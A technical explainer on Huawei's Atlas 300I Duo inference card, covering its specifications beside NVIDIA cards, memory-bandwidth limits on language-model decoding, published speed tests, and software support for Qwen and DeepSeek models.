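# Huawei's Atlas 300I Duo inference card

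## What the card is, and its specifications beside NVIDIA's

The Atlas 300I Duo is a server accelerator card made by Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications and computing company. An accelerator card does the heavy arithmetic of AI programs in place of the server's main processor. The Duo has two Ascend 310P chips and either 48 or 96 GB of memory. It is built for inference, which means running a model that has already been trained. It cannot be used for training, according to Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card User Guide 12* (2025). In China, the models it runs include language models such as distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are smaller models trained to imitate the large reasoning model of the Chinese company DeepSeek.

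Outside China, the card became known in 2025, mostly for its memory. Hardware Corner's *Huawei’s Atlas 300I Duo offers 96GB VRAM for local LLMs under $1500* (2025) presented it to hobbyists as a cheap way to fit large models in memory. The usual alternative is an NVIDIA card, but most of NVIDIA's single-slot inference cards have no more than 24 GB. The Atlas's other important specifications are less impressive than its memory capacity.

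### What limits a language model on such a card

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are billions of numbers arranged in layers. It reads and writes text as tokens (words or pieces of words). In the first stage, prefill, the model reads the whole prompt at once. The chip fetches each weight from memory and uses it for every token of the prompt, so the chip spends most of its time on arithmetic. In the second stage, decode, the model writes its answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to fetch the weights again for each token and does very little arithmetic with them.

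For one user, then, how fast the model generates text depends on memory bandwidth, the number of gigabytes per second the chip can read from its memory. A server can partly offset this limit by processing several requests together (the number is called the batch size), because each read of the weights then serves all of them. Batching raises the card's total output but doesn't speed up any one user's answer.

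Quantization helps more directly by storing the weights in fewer bits, which leaves less to read, at some risk to accuracy. Developers usually publish models with 16 bits, or two bytes, per weight. The most important form for this card is W8A8, which uses 8 bits for both the weights and the values the model computes from them, so the chip can also use its faster 8-bit arithmetic.

Tensor parallelism splits every layer across several chips. With two chips, each holds half of the weights and both read their halves at the same time, which in principle doubles the bandwidth. However, the chips must exchange partial results in every layer before either can continue.

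### The Ascend 310P and its relatives

Huawei's first two Ascend chips were the 910 and the 310. When they were introduced, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported that the 910, with a maximum power of 350 watts, belonged to a "Max" series and the 310 to a "Mini" series. Both chips use Huawei's Da Vinci architecture. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (2026) describes the core of that architecture as a combination of a unit for multiplying matrices, a unit for simpler operations on lists of numbers, and an engine that moves data between levels of memory.

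The original 310 was a small, low-power chip. TechInsights placed the module that carried it among systems using less than 10 watts, and Huawei Cloud's *Atlas 200 AI Accelerator Card* (2022) lists two Da Vinci cores and 16 trillion 8-bit operations a second (16 TOPS). The clearest figures for a single 310P come from a seller's sheet for the one-chip Atlas 300I Pro on Frbiz, a trade marketplace, which lists eight Da Vinci cores, 140 TOPS and 204.8 GB/s of bandwidth. A seller's sheet is weak evidence by itself, but these numbers are half of what Huawei publishes for the Duo, as expected for a card with two of the chips.

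The 310's memory interface is 128 bits wide and runs at 3,200 megabits a second per line, which gives 51.2 GB/s. The 310P therefore has almost nine times the 310's 8-bit speed but only four times its bandwidth. That is a sensible trade for classifying images, but decode benefits more from bandwidth than from compute.

The 310P also ships in other configurations. Advantech's *MIC-ATL3S 国产自主处理器* (2025), an industrial computer's datasheet, lists a 310P with 16 processor cores and 176 TOPS, compared with 8 processor cores and 140 TOPS for the chip on the Atlas 300I Pro. At the same speed per Da Vinci core, 176 TOPS would take ten of those cores. The cards therefore probably use versions of the chip with some cores switched off.

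It is unclear who manufactures the 310P. Huawei's specifications list neither a foundry nor a process, and the available information about related chips doesn't settle the question. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined*, Taiwan's TSMC made the original Ascend 910, while the later 910B is believed to come from SMIC in China. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, also says SMIC makes the 910B. The Tom's Hardware article includes an image of a little-known chip, the Ascend 610, which has 16 general-purpose cores and eight Da Vinci cores and seems similar to the 310P. But Tom's Hardware only speculates that SMIC makes the 610, and the similarity is not enough to infer that SMIC also makes the 310P.

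The launch date is also unclear, but it was before October 2025. Red Hot Cyber's *Huawei launches data center AI card* (2025) treated the card as new on 21 October that year, but Hardware Corner had found it on Alibaba in August. Huawei had last updated the user guide in April, when it was already in its twelfth issue, which suggests the card had been out for some time.

By then the card was far from Huawei's best AI hardware. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) describes the Ascend 910 in Huawei's large 2025 systems, which has two dies, each with 24 matrix cores, and eight stacks of memory in one package. Epoch AI, a research group, lists the Ascend 950PR for 2026 with 128 GB of memory and a bandwidth of 1.6 terabytes a second, about eight times that of one 310P.

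### What Huawei specifies

According to Huawei, the whole card has 16 Da Vinci AI cores, 16 general-purpose cores of Huawei's own design running at 1.9 GHz, and 48 or 96 GB of LPDDR4X, a low-power memory common in phones. The memory has error correction and a total bandwidth of 408 GB/s. The card fills one slot, is 26.7 cm long, and plugs into a 16-lane PCIe 4.0 connector. Huawei lists a peak speed of 280 TOPS with 8-bit numbers and a maximum power of 150 watts. The card has an extra 12-volt cable for power.

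Each of the card's two chips provides half of these totals and appears to software as a separate device with its own memory. The 96 GB card is a pair of 48 GB accelerators on one board, and a model larger than 48 GB has to be split between them. On the cheaper version, the limit is 24 GB.

Much of the rest of the specification concerns video and image processing, which doesn't help run a text model. Dedicated circuits can decode 256 streams of 1080p video at 30 frames a second, or 32 streams of 4K at 60. They can also encode 48 streams of 1080p and decode 1,024 4K JPEG images a second. NVIDIA's T4, an older inference card, decodes up to 38 full-HD streams, according to the company's *Tesla T4*.

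Huawei designed the card mainly for video analysis. It advertises real-time analysis of 128 HD video channels, half the number the card can decode. The product page, Huawei's *Atlas 300I Duo Inference Card*, lists smart cities, smart transport, content review, text recognition, speech and video analysis as uses, but not language models. Huawei's *Atlas 300I Inference Card* similarly promotes an older card for its ability to handle 80 channels of live video. The Duo's software can also divide each chip into as many as seven virtual ones, which suits a server running many small recognition models side by side but doesn't help with one large language model. The card found a later use with language models because it happened to have a large memory.

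Hardware reviewers at Gamers Nexus took apart an Atlas 300I Duo in October 2025. According to Red Hot Cyber, they found a graphene pad, an aluminium heatsink and no fan, so the server has to blow air through the card. They judged the construction simpler than that of NVIDIA's workstation cards. They could not run the card in a desktop computer and planned to get a Huawei Atlas 800 server with a Kunpeng 920, Huawei's own server processor. The teardown therefore provides evidence about the card's construction but not its speed. Huawei names the Atlas 800 (model 3000) as a supported host and keeps a directory of certified servers from other makers, so the choice is wider than Huawei's own machines but far narrower than all PCs.

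Some errors about the card have spread in press and sellers' accounts. Red Hot Cyber lists 80 TOPS where Huawei lists 280, although the article's own figures of 1.86 TOPS per watt and 150 watts give 279. It also lists 8 connector lanes instead of 16. Hypertek's *Huawei Servers*, a dealer's catalogue, is less accurate, listing 44 TOPS, 75 watts and 32 HD streams. Two of the original 310 chips would decode exactly 32 streams, so the dealer may have confused the generations.

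### The ceiling on decode speed

Because decode has to read the weights once for every token, a single division gives the fastest speed that one user can hope for:

**tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes of weights read per token**

A dense model uses all its weights for every token. With 32 billion parameters at 8 bits, such a model occupies about 33 GB. One chip reads 204 GB/s, which allows about 6 tokens a second (204 ÷ 33). If both chips share the work by tensor parallelism, the rate is about 12 tokens a second (408 ÷ 33). The time per output token, which is the delay between one token and the next, is 162 milliseconds on one chip and 81 on two.

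Six tokens a second is roughly reading speed, which is bearable for a short reply. But reasoning models such as the DeepSeek distillations write out their working before they answer. If the working runs to 2,000 tokens, the user waits more than five minutes for the answer to begin on one chip, or nearly three minutes on two.

The arithmetic units are idle for almost all of that time. Each parameter takes about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the 32-billion-parameter model needs about 64 billion operations per token. At 280 TOPS, these take less than a quarter of a millisecond of the 81-millisecond wait. The card would have to serve around 340 requests at once for arithmetic to take as long as memory access. It can't do that with a model of this size, because the weights leave only 63 GB free on a 96 GB card. That is less than 0.2 GB per request for the cache,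 which stores results from the conversation so far.

The cache also lowers the maximum speed, because the chip reads it along with the weights for each token. If the cache grows to 3 GB, one chip's maximum falls from 6.2 tokens a second to 5.7. Chips also fall short of their rated bandwidth in practice, and exchanging data between two chips takes time.

The maximum speed depends heavily on the model. A dense 70-billion-parameter model at 8 bits needs about 70 GB, more than one chip holds, and the two chips together can generate at most 5.8 tokens a second. Storing the weights in 4 bits would double that limit. Mixture-of-experts models suit the card's large but slow memory better because they use only part of their parameters for each token. A model that uses 3 billion parameters per token could in theory generate 68 tokens a second on one chip, however many others it keeps in memory.

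The formula can also be used to check published speeds. Hardware Corner states that the two chips' bandwidths do not combine for inference, but it also quotes about 15 tokens a second for Qwen3 32B, a dense model of the size used in the example above. At that speed, one chip's 204 GB/s allows 13.6 GB to be read per token, which would require weights of little more than 3 bits each. Both chips together could read 27 GB per token, which is still too little for 8-bit weights. So the test either used weights smaller than 8 bits, added up the output of several users, or ran software that checks several guessed tokens in one pass. Hardware Corner doesn't give the precision or the batch size. Its claim about bandwidth is true when the two chips work separately, but with tensor parallelism they can largely combine their bandwidth.

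### Beside NVIDIA's cards

NVIDIA publishes figures for three comparable cards, the T4 in a 2019 datasheet and the A10 and newer L4 on product pages. It designed the L20 and H20 for the Chinese market, to stay within American export limits. Official documents for the H20 are hard to find. In *Do we have manual/datasheet for NVIDIA H20*, a thread on NVIDIA's forum, a prospective buyer, 12150073, asked for these documents and was told to try the sales team. The memory and speed figures for the L20 and H20 therefore come from Tom's Hardware's *New Nvidia AI GPUs designed to get around US export bans*, and the L20's power from TechPowerUp. The reseller Viperatech lists the H20's power as 400 watts. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei unveils new Atlas 350 AI accelerator* implies the same figure by putting Huawei's newer 600-watt card 200 watts above it.

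NVIDIA often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a mode that skips zeros in specially prepared models and doubles the advertised figure. The 8-bit speeds below exclude it. The last column divides memory capacity by bandwidth to give the shortest possible time per token for a dense model that fills the card. For the Duo, this assumes that both chips share the work.

| Card | Memory | Bandwidth | 8-bit speed | Maximum power | Time to read all memory once |
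|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas 300I Duo | 96 GB (2 × 48) | 408 GB/s (2 × 204) | 280 TOPS | 150 W | 235 ms |
| NVIDIA T4 | 16 GB | 300 GB/s | 130 TOPS | 70 W | 53 ms |
| NVIDIA A10 | 24 GB | 600 GB/s | 250 TOPS | 150 W | 40 ms |
| NVIDIA L4 | 24 GB | 300 GB/s | 242 TOPS | 72 W | 80 ms |
| NVIDIA L20 | 48 GB | 864 GB/s | 239 TOPS | 275 W | 56 ms |
| NVIDIA H20 | 96 GB | 4,000 GB/s | 296 TOPS | 400 W | 24 ms |

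(For the T4, NVIDIA's product page has "320+" GB/s instead of the datasheet's 300. It makes no difference here.)

The A10 is the closest match in build, with the same single slot, the same 150 watts and nearly the same 8-bit speed. It has a quarter of the Duo's memory but about 50% more bandwidth, so its maximum speed is higher for any model that fits in 24 GB. The Duo's advantage is with larger models, although it lacks the extra bandwidth that comes with adding NVIDIA cards for memory. Matching its 96 GB would take four L4s, which would fill four slots and draw 288 watts but provide 1,200 GB/s of bandwidth.

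The type of memory explains most of this. The 310P very likely has a 384-bit interface, because 384 data lines running at 4,266 megabits a second each, the top rate of the LPDDR4X standard, give its bandwidth of 204.8 GB/s. The L20's interface is also 384 bits wide, according to TechPowerUp, but its graphics memory runs at 18,000 megabits a second per line.

Huawei also calls the card's 1.86 TOPS per watt "industry-leading". That is higher than the figures for NVIDIA's A10, L20 and H20, but the T4 matches it, with 130 TOPS at 70 watts according to NVIDIA's 2019 datasheet, and the L4 reaches about 3.4.

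The Duo has the same memory capacity as the H20 and comes within about 5 percent of its 8-bit speed, but the H20's bandwidth is almost ten times as high, or nearly twenty times that of a single 310P. For the 32-billion-parameter model at 8 bits, the H20's ceiling is about 121 tokens a second for one user, and the Duo's is 12. The two cards are much closer in prefill. A 2,000-token prompt requires about 128 trillion operations on that model, which would take the Duo 0.46 seconds and the H20 0.43 if both ran at their peaks. On paper, a buyer who feeds in long documents and wants one-line answers loses little speed by choosing the Duo, which draws 150 watts instead of 400, but a buyer who wants long answers gets only about a tenth of the H20's speed.

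## Measured speed on language models

The specifications set an upper limit on the card's speed, but few people have published measurements of its actual speed. The most detailed come from Huawei, which tested a model it had designed partly for this card. The others come from users who ran ordinary open models.

### Huawei's test with Pangu Pro MoE

*Pangu Pro MoE* (Huawei's Pangu Team, 2025) describes a mixture-of-experts model that has 72 billion parameters and uses about 16 billion of them for each token. Most of the parameters belong to "experts", small networks inside each layer.

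The Pangu Pro MoE team chose the model's dimensions by simulating candidates with 60 to 80 billion parameters that differed in width, number of layers and number of experts. It simulated each one on the Atlas 300I Duo and on the Atlas 800I A2, a server with larger Ascend accelerators. The team wanted the highest total output that kept the time per output token under 100 milliseconds on the Duo and under 50 on the 800I A2. The candidate that did best on both machines became Pangu Pro MoE, so running this model is about as favourable a test as the Duo could get.

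A model of this kind has to spread its experts over several chips, which easily divides the work unevenly. In the usual design, each token goes to the experts that score highest for it. If most of these are on one chip, the other chips finish early and wait. The team simulated 16 tokens, each assigned at random to 8 of 64 experts spread over 8 chips, and found that some imbalance was almost certain.

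Pangu Pro MoE instead divides its 64 experts into eight groups of eight, and each token uses the best-scoring expert from every group. Chips that hold the same number of groups then always process the same number of tokens. A token can't use its two best experts if they belong to the same group, but this doesn't seem to hurt the model much. In Huawei's own evaluation, it scored 73.7 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, while the open model Qwen3-32B scored 68.2. Qwen3-32B did better on the programming test LiveCodeBench, with 62.6 to Pangu's 59.6.

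For decode, the team used four cards, which have eight chips in total. Each of the server's two CPUs controls four chips, and traffic between the two sets adds delay. To reduce this traffic, the layout handles attention differently from the rest of the model. Attention, which relates each token to earlier ones, has only about 5 percent of the parameters, so each set of chips keeps its own copy of the attention weights and handles half of the requests. Each set can then finish the attention calculation without involving the other CPU.

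The experts are far larger, and the team spread them over all eight chips in four pairs. Each pair holds two of the groups and splits every expert in half between its two chips. This layout limits traffic between the CPUs but can't remove it, because the experts' results still have to cross.

The results below are for 2,048-token prompts and W8A8 quantization. Throughput is per card on the Duo and per accelerator on the 800I A2.

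| Test | Atlas 300I Duo | Atlas 800I A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill, two prompts at once | 1,055 tokens/s | 4,828 tokens/s |
| Decode, one request | about 50 ms per token | 18.4 ms per token |
| Decode, many requests, under 100 ms per token | 201 tokens/s (80 requests) | 1,148 tokens/s (456 requests) |
| The same with multi-token prediction | 321 tokens/s (128 requests) | 1,528 tokens/s (584 requests) |

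The team used two Duo cards for prefill and four for decode. The four decode cards together generate about 800 tokens a second, or 201 per card. With 80 requests running at once, each user gets about 10 tokens a second. A single user of all four cards gets about 20.

Multi-token prediction adds a small module that predicts additional tokens, which the main model checks in one pass. Each correct prediction saves a separate pass through the weights. This let the team raise the number of requests from 80 to 128 without going over 100 milliseconds. However, the 321 figure depends on the main model accepting most of the predictions. Huawei describes the acceptance rate only as "high", and it varies with how predictable the text is.

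Quantization reduced accuracy slightly. With 8-bit weights, the model lost 0.4 to 0.8 points on the four tests that the team repeated. With 4-bit weights, which would roughly halve the data to read, it lost 1.2 to 3.7 points.

### How close Pangu comes to the card's limits

The prefill speed of 1,055 tokens a second amounts to about 35 trillion operations a second on each card, assuming two operations per active parameter for each token. That is one eighth of the 280 TOPS that Huawei advertises. At that rate, one card would take nearly 4 seconds to process a 2,000-token prompt on a dense model with 32 billion parameters, compared with 0.46 seconds at the advertised rate.

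Decode for one request is also much slower than memory bandwidth allows. Each token requires about 16.5 GB of weights, which eight chips can together read in 10 milliseconds, but the measured time was about 50. The chips use their bandwidth much better with 80 requests. The tokens then collectively select nearly every expert, so the chips must read all 72 GB of weights, which takes at least 44 milliseconds. The caches of 80 conversations add about 20 more if the team stored them in 16 bits, so reading memory would account for roughly 64 of the measured 99.5 milliseconds.

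In both cases, 35 to 40 milliseconds remain for everything else, such as launching operations and passing data between chips. This rough estimate suggests that every step has a large fixed delay, which matters most when there is only one user.

Such a delay would also limit how much speed the card can gain from models that use very few parameters per token. With 3 billion active parameters, an extra 40 milliseconds per step would cut one chip's maximum speed from 68 tokens a second to about 18. A single chip would probably do somewhat better than that, because it doesn't have to exchange data with another chip.

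Huawei compared Pangu Pro MoE with two dense models, but only on the 800I A2. With many requests, Pangu's decode output was 18 percent higher than that of a dense model with 32 billion parameters and 97 percent higher than that of one with 72 billion. With a single request, the smaller dense model was slightly faster, taking 16.3 milliseconds per token compared with Pangu's 18.4, even though it reads about twice as many weights. Pangu's grouped design should help more on the Duo, where reading weights takes longer, but Huawei has not published a comparison with dense models on that card.

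*Pangu Pro MoE* also claims an "excellent cost-to-performance ratio" for the Duo without giving a price. Based on the plain decode figures, a Duo would be better value than one 800I A2 accelerator only if it cost less than about 18 percent as much. Huawei didn't test any NVIDIA cards, so the results can't show how the Duo compares with them on value.

Huawei's engineers chose the model, wrote special operations for the chips, and set the number of requests so that the delay was just under 100 milliseconds. Their figures therefore reflect what experts on the hardware can achieve, and someone who downloads an ordinary open model will probably get lower speeds.

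### A user's test with Qwen3

*Ascend Plugin*, a page of notes on the DesistDaydream site last changed in May 2026, reports the most complete user test. The test ran two open models with 16-bit weights on four chips, the equivalent of two cards. It used vLLM-Ascend 0.18.0rc1, a preliminary release of the plugin that lets the open-source serving program vLLM run on Ascend chips. The software ran in eager mode, in which the CPU launches the model's operations one at a time. Each request had a 256-token prompt of random text and a 128-token answer.

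| Model | Requests at once | Total output | Time per output token | Wait for first token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 1 | 7.65 tokens/s | 129 ms | 0.33 s |
| Qwen3-32B | 8 | 47.3 tokens/s | 154 ms | 2.07 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1 | 16.4 tokens/s | 60 ms | 0.12 s |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 8 | 140.3 tokens/s | 52 ms | 0.71 s |

These figures come from the online tests, in which a separate program sends requests to a running server. The author also ran offline tests, which gave about 70 tokens a second for Qwen3-32B. Those results are harder to interpret because the commands specify 256 prompt tokens per request, while the output shows 1,024.

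At 7.65 tokens a second, 2,000 tokens of reasoning would take more than four minutes. Serving eight users at once raises total output about sixfold and slows each user's text only a little, but the wait for the first token grows to two seconds, even with these short prompts.

The Qwen3-32B result also shows that the chips' bandwidths can combine, contrary to what Hardware Corner had written. At 16 bits, the model's weights take up about 66 GB, which is too much for one chip, so the software has to divide them among the four. If the chips took turns reading their shares of the weights, the model could generate at most 3.1 tokens a second, the same limit as for a single chip with enough memory. If all four read at the same time, the limit is 12.4 tokens a second.

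The measured speed of 7.65 is about 62 percent of the higher limit and well over twice the lower one. It requires reading about 500 GB/s, which is more than two chips can provide, so at least three of the four must have been reading at once. Each card has two chips, so at least one card must have had both reading at the same time. One user's test is enough to refute a claim that this never happens.

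### The cost of running a model in eager mode

The small model, Qwen3-0.6B, gave a very different result. It has only about 1.2 GB of weights at 16 bits, which four chips could in theory read almost 700 times a second. The user got 16.4 tokens a second, about 2 percent of that. With eight requests at once, the time per token fell from 60 to 52 milliseconds. Since eight times as many tokens took no longer, neither reading memory nor doing arithmetic can be the main limit on this model. The most likely explanation is a fixed overhead on every step.

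Eager mode would cause such a delay because the CPU has to launch every operation separately, and on a small model each one finishes so quickly that the chip spends most of its time waiting for the next. The four chips also have to exchange results in every layer, which takes some time however small the model is. The online tests can't separate these two causes.

The same overhead may be slowing down the larger model. Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers, so its 60 milliseconds come to about 2.2 milliseconds per layer. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers, and at the same rate a step would take about 138 milliseconds, slightly more than the 129 that the user measured. So it may be partly a coincidence that Qwen3-32B reached 62 percent of its bandwidth limit. Better software might bring it closer to that limit of 12.4 tokens a second on the same cards.

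Users of Huawei's larger chips have had a similar problem. In *Question about vllm-ascend performance on server with 8\*910B3*, a May 2025 thread on vLLM's forum, someone reported only about 10 tokens a second for Qwen3-32B on four Ascend 910B3 chips. Huawei's figure works out to about 61 tokens a second for a dense model of that size on four 800I A2 accelerators, which belong to the same 910B family. Even if Huawei's use of 8-bit weights accounts for a factor of two, a threefold gap remains, most likely because of the software.

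The plugin can run faster than the DesistDaydream test showed, because that test used an early release. The guide for the final 0.18.0 release, vLLM's *Atlas 300I DUO*, lists support for graph mode during decode. In graph mode, the software records a sequence of operations once and then replays it as a whole, which removes most of the launch overhead. According to the vLLM guide of June 2026, the software can record only two sequences for Qwen3-32B on several chips, each for a fixed batch size. Batches of other sizes have to be padded to fit, but that shouldn't slow the card much because it has so much spare arithmetic capacity.

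It isn't clear how much faster the card is in graph mode. The June guide gives no speeds, and vLLM's August 2026 guide, *Qwen3.5-27B/Qwen3.6-27B*, gives benchmark commands but no results for the Duo. The DesistDaydream test would be easy to repeat in graph mode, since its author published every command.

### Other reports

Two shorter reports are consistent with these results, although neither is strong evidence. In *Npu 310p3 的生成速率* ("Generation speed of the NPU 310P3"), a thread on vLLM's forum, a user ran Qwen2.5-72B with 16-bit weights on eight chips and got between 6 and 7 tokens a second. The ceiling for eight chips is about 11, so the fraction reached is similar to that for Qwen3-32B. The software was release 0.9.2rc1, which could run the card only in eager mode, according to vLLM's guide to the Atlas 300I series, *单节点(Atlas 300I 系列)*. The user does not say how many requests were running.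 If there were several, each ran more slowly than this.

The other report, Jishuzhan's *华为昇腾310P废物利用* (roughly, "Putting the discarded Ascend 310P to use"), gives 15 tokens a second for Qwen3-8B with 8-bit weights on a single chip. The model takes up about 8 GB, which limits one chip to at most about 25 tokens a second, or somewhat more because the author also compressed the weights. The software was MindIE, Huawei's program for serving language models. The write-up doesn't give the prompt length or the number of requests. If there was only one request, the speed is comfortable for reading, and a model of this size may be the most practical choice for a single user of the card.

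Hardware Corner's unsourced figure of 15 tokens a second for Qwen3-32B is too high for one card serving a single user with ordinary 8-bit weights, but two cards might reach it. Their ceiling would be about 25 tokens a second, and 15 is 60 percent of that, close to the percentage the DesistDaydream user achieved with 16-bit weights. It is only a guess that the figure came from two cards, and it isn't a reliable guide to the speed of one.

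Many hobbyists would use llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on local hardware. Debian's *CANN.md*, a copy of the program's documentation for Ascend chips, lists the Atlas 300I Duo as a verified device, which means someone has run the program on the card. The listing doesn't indicate how fast it ran, and published llama.cpp timings for the Duo are hard to find.

### No direct test beside NVIDIA

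Nobody seems to have published a test of the Duo and an NVIDIA card on the same model with the same settings. The closest substitute is to compare the Duo's measured speed with an estimate based on an NVIDIA card's theoretical maximum. NVIDIA's H20 has enough memory for Qwen3-32B at 16 bits, and its bandwidth would allow at most about 61 tokens a second for one user. If it reached 62 percent of its maximum, as the two Duo cards did, it would generate about 38 tokens a second, five times as many as the pair. The real gap could well be larger because NVIDIA's software is more mature, though graph mode might narrow it.

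The comparison is less certain for prefill, where the Duo and the H20 have nearly the same rated peak speed. Huawei's engineers reached only an eighth of that peak on the Duo, with a model they had designed for it. The H20 would also fall short of its peak. Without a measurement of both cards on the same prompts, their similar specifications are not good evidence that they process long documents equally fast.

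## Software support and running DeepSeek models

The Atlas 300I Duo can run the distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, but nobody seems to have published an example of it running the full R1 or any other full-size DeepSeek model. The full R1 is a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters, of which it uses about 37 billion for each token. The distilled versions, which also carry the DeepSeek-R1 name, are open Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters that DeepSeek trained further on R1's output.

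### Which DeepSeek models the card can run

Huawei lists the Duo as supported for five of the six distilled models in MindIE-LLM, the language-model part of its MindIE serving software. The last column below gives the theoretical maximum for one user, assuming 8-bit weights and all the chips on the recommended number of cards reading their memory at once.

| Distilled model | Cards listed | Cards recommended | Maximum decode speed |
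|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 1 or 2 | 1 | 230 tokens/s |
| Qwen-7B | 1 or 2 | 1 | 54 tokens/s |
| Llama-8B | 1, 2 or 4 | 1 | 51 tokens/s |
| Qwen-14B | 2 or 4 | 2 | 55 tokens/s |
| Qwen-32B | 1, 2 or 4 | 2 | 25 tokens/s |
| Llama-70B | none | none | 12 tokens/s (on two cards) |

The smallest models will fall far short of these speeds because every step has a fixed delay, which limited even Qwen3-0.6B to 16 tokens a second in eager mode.

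Huawei marks the full-size DeepSeek models as unsupported on the Duo, including V3, V3.1, V3.2 and R1-0528, the May 2025 update of R1. Memory is part of the problem. At 8 bits, R1's weights take up 671 GB. In *Ascend Plugin*, the user DesistDaydream quotes an error message that shows 43.24 GiB (about 46 GB) of usable memory per chip. With two chips per card, seven cards would be slightly too small for the weights, and eight would have only about 70 GB to spare. The largest Duo setup that Huawei lists for a text model has four cards. R1 would fit on four cards with 4-bit weights, but Huawei lists a 4-bit format only for models that it marks as unsupported on the Duo.

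Memory can't be the whole explanation, because Huawei also rules out the 236-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V2-Chat while listing Qwen3-235B, which needs almost the same amount of memory, for four cards. DeepSeek's unusual form of attention is a likelier obstacle. R1 uses multi-head latent attention in all its layers, as Huawei's *Introduction* to a DeepSeek tuning guide explains, and V2 uses it too. This method saves memory by storing a compressed version of the cache, but it needs its own operations on the chip, and Huawei may not have written them for the 310P. This is only a guess. Huawei also excludes the small DeepSeek-MoE-16B, which has ordinary attention, so it may just have put its effort into other models.

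The list also has at least one mistake. Huawei lists four Duo cards as the hardware for Qwen3-Coder-480B, with 8 bits as the smallest format. At 8 bits, the weights would take 480 GB, but four cards have only 384 GB of memory. Someone probably copied the hardware entry from the 235-billion-parameter model. A buyer should check any large model's size against the cards' memory before relying on its entry.

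Huawei's larger servers can run the full R1. According to vLLM Ascend's *DeepSeek-R1*, this requires either one Atlas 800 A3 server with sixteen 64 GB chips or two Atlas 800 A2 servers with eight each. Each option provides 1,024 GB of memory, leaving around 350 GB for caches and working memory after the 8-bit weights are loaded.

DeepSeek said in December 2026 that Huawei's newer Ascend 950 already handles substantial live traffic for its V4.1 Flash model, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). vLLM-Ascend had added full support for DeepSeek-V4 on the Ascend 950 in June 2026, according to its *Release Notes* (2026). Neither fact is evidence that the 310P can serve these models, even though sellers and buyers may call both chips "Ascend".

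### Huawei's guide for the 70B model

Huawei has published a guide to running the largest distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, on two Duo cards, although the model is missing from the Duo's entries on the support list. The guide dates from June 2025, according to Huawei's *What's New* (2026), and is part of the documentation for Kunpeng, Huawei's line of server processors. The test machine in Huawei's *Environment* has a Kunpeng 920 processor, two Duo cards, the openEuler 22.03 operating system and MindIE 2.0.RC1. That version of MindIE has no public download link, so users have to ask Huawei's technical support for it.

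Huawei admits in the guide's introduction that running the model directly on this hardware gives "suboptimal performance", and says its systems need to be faster to remain competitive. The guide therefore covers tuning as well as installation. The admission is credible because Huawei has no reason to understate the speed of its own products, but it doesn't indicate how large the problem is.

The card's specifications limit what tuning can achieve. At 16 bits the weights take up about 141 GB and fit on two 96 GB cards, whose four chips could generate at most 5.8 tokens a second for one user. At 8 bits the weights shrink to 71 GB and the maximum doubles to about 11.5. If the software reached 60 percent of that, roughly what it reached with Qwen3-32B on two cards, the user would get 7 tokens a second and wait almost five minutes for 2,000 tokens of reasoning. Huawei doesn't specify which version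 of the card it used, and only the 8-bit weights would fit on two 48 GB cards.

Quantization is therefore the most valuable change a user could make. Huawei added quantization tuning to a similar guide for the larger Atlas 800I A2 server in September 2025. Huawei's list of updates, which runs to September 2026, has no such entry for the Duo guide.

Huawei leaves the distilled 70B model off the card's support list, even though it wrote a Kunpeng guide for the model. The list includes the slightly larger Qwen2-72B on one, two or four Duos, so size isn't the reason. Llama 3.1 70B is also missing, so Huawei may never have tested large Llama models on the card for the main list. In separate instructions for the distilled 70B model, Huawei gives a test command for eight accelerators in an Atlas 800I A2. The Kunpeng guide is good evidence that the model can run on two Duos, but Huawei may not check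 this with each new version of MindIE. The distilled 32B model is a safer choice, and its maximum speed is about twice as high.

### How vLLM-Ascend came to support the card

vLLM-Ascend, the open-source alternative to MindIE, took about a year to support the card well. Its developers first added the Atlas 300I series in release 0.9.1rc1 in June 2025, and the *Release note* (2025) calls this support experimental. They kept it out of the stable 0.9.1 branch to protect that version's quality while they worked on the card's speed. Release 0.9.2rc1 in July had better speed and working W8A8 quantization.

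Support must have lapsed after that, because vLLM Ascend's *Releases* lists it as "back now" in the entry for 0.14.0rc1. That release could run only basic dense models and vision-language models on the card, and only in eager mode.

The biggest step was release 0.18.0 in April 2026. vLLM Ascend's *Release Notes* (2026) describe it as the first to support the 310P, "with huge performance optimization". Earlier previews had already supported the chip, so this was probably the first finished release to do so. The developers give no speeds, so the improvement is hard to check.

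Release 0.18.0 has W8A8 quantization and a sparse, compressed variant called W8A8SC. The quantization tool simplifies the weights so that they compress well, and the chip decompresses them as it reads them. This suits the Duo, whose main weakness is memory bandwidth. The *Foundation Model Support Matrix* for MindStudio, Huawei's set of development tools, recommends using the Duo's decompression feature for the best performance. It also says that only MindIE supports sparse formats, which seems out of date now that vLLM-Ascend has one.

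The ready-made W8A8SC weights that vLLM-Ascend's developers recommend are already divided for one chip (Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B) or four (Qwen3-32B), so someone with a single card would need a different version of the 32B weights. The recommended models don't include any of the DeepSeek distillations, although these are ordinary dense models and should be easier to run than the full R1.

In June 2026, release 0.21.0rc1 added graph mode and multi-token prediction for Qwen3.5 on the 310P. Official support for Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B on the Duo began with release 0.23.0rc1, dated 20 July 2026. That release also fixed garbled output and crashes when Qwen3.5 used multi-token prediction on this chip, so earlier versions are a poor choice for these models. The final 0.23.0 release is now out, and the plugin's DeepSeek-R1 guide already uses it.

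The card also needs a different version of CANN, Huawei's base software for Ascend chips and its equivalent of NVIDIA's CUDA. Release 0.18.0 used CANN 8.5.1 on most chips but needed 9.0.0 on the 310P. In 0.21.0rc1, the larger chips used 9.0.0, while the 310P needed a beta of 9.1.0. The developers provide separate container images for the 310P so that users don't have to assemble the right combination themselves.

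### Documented limits and their causes

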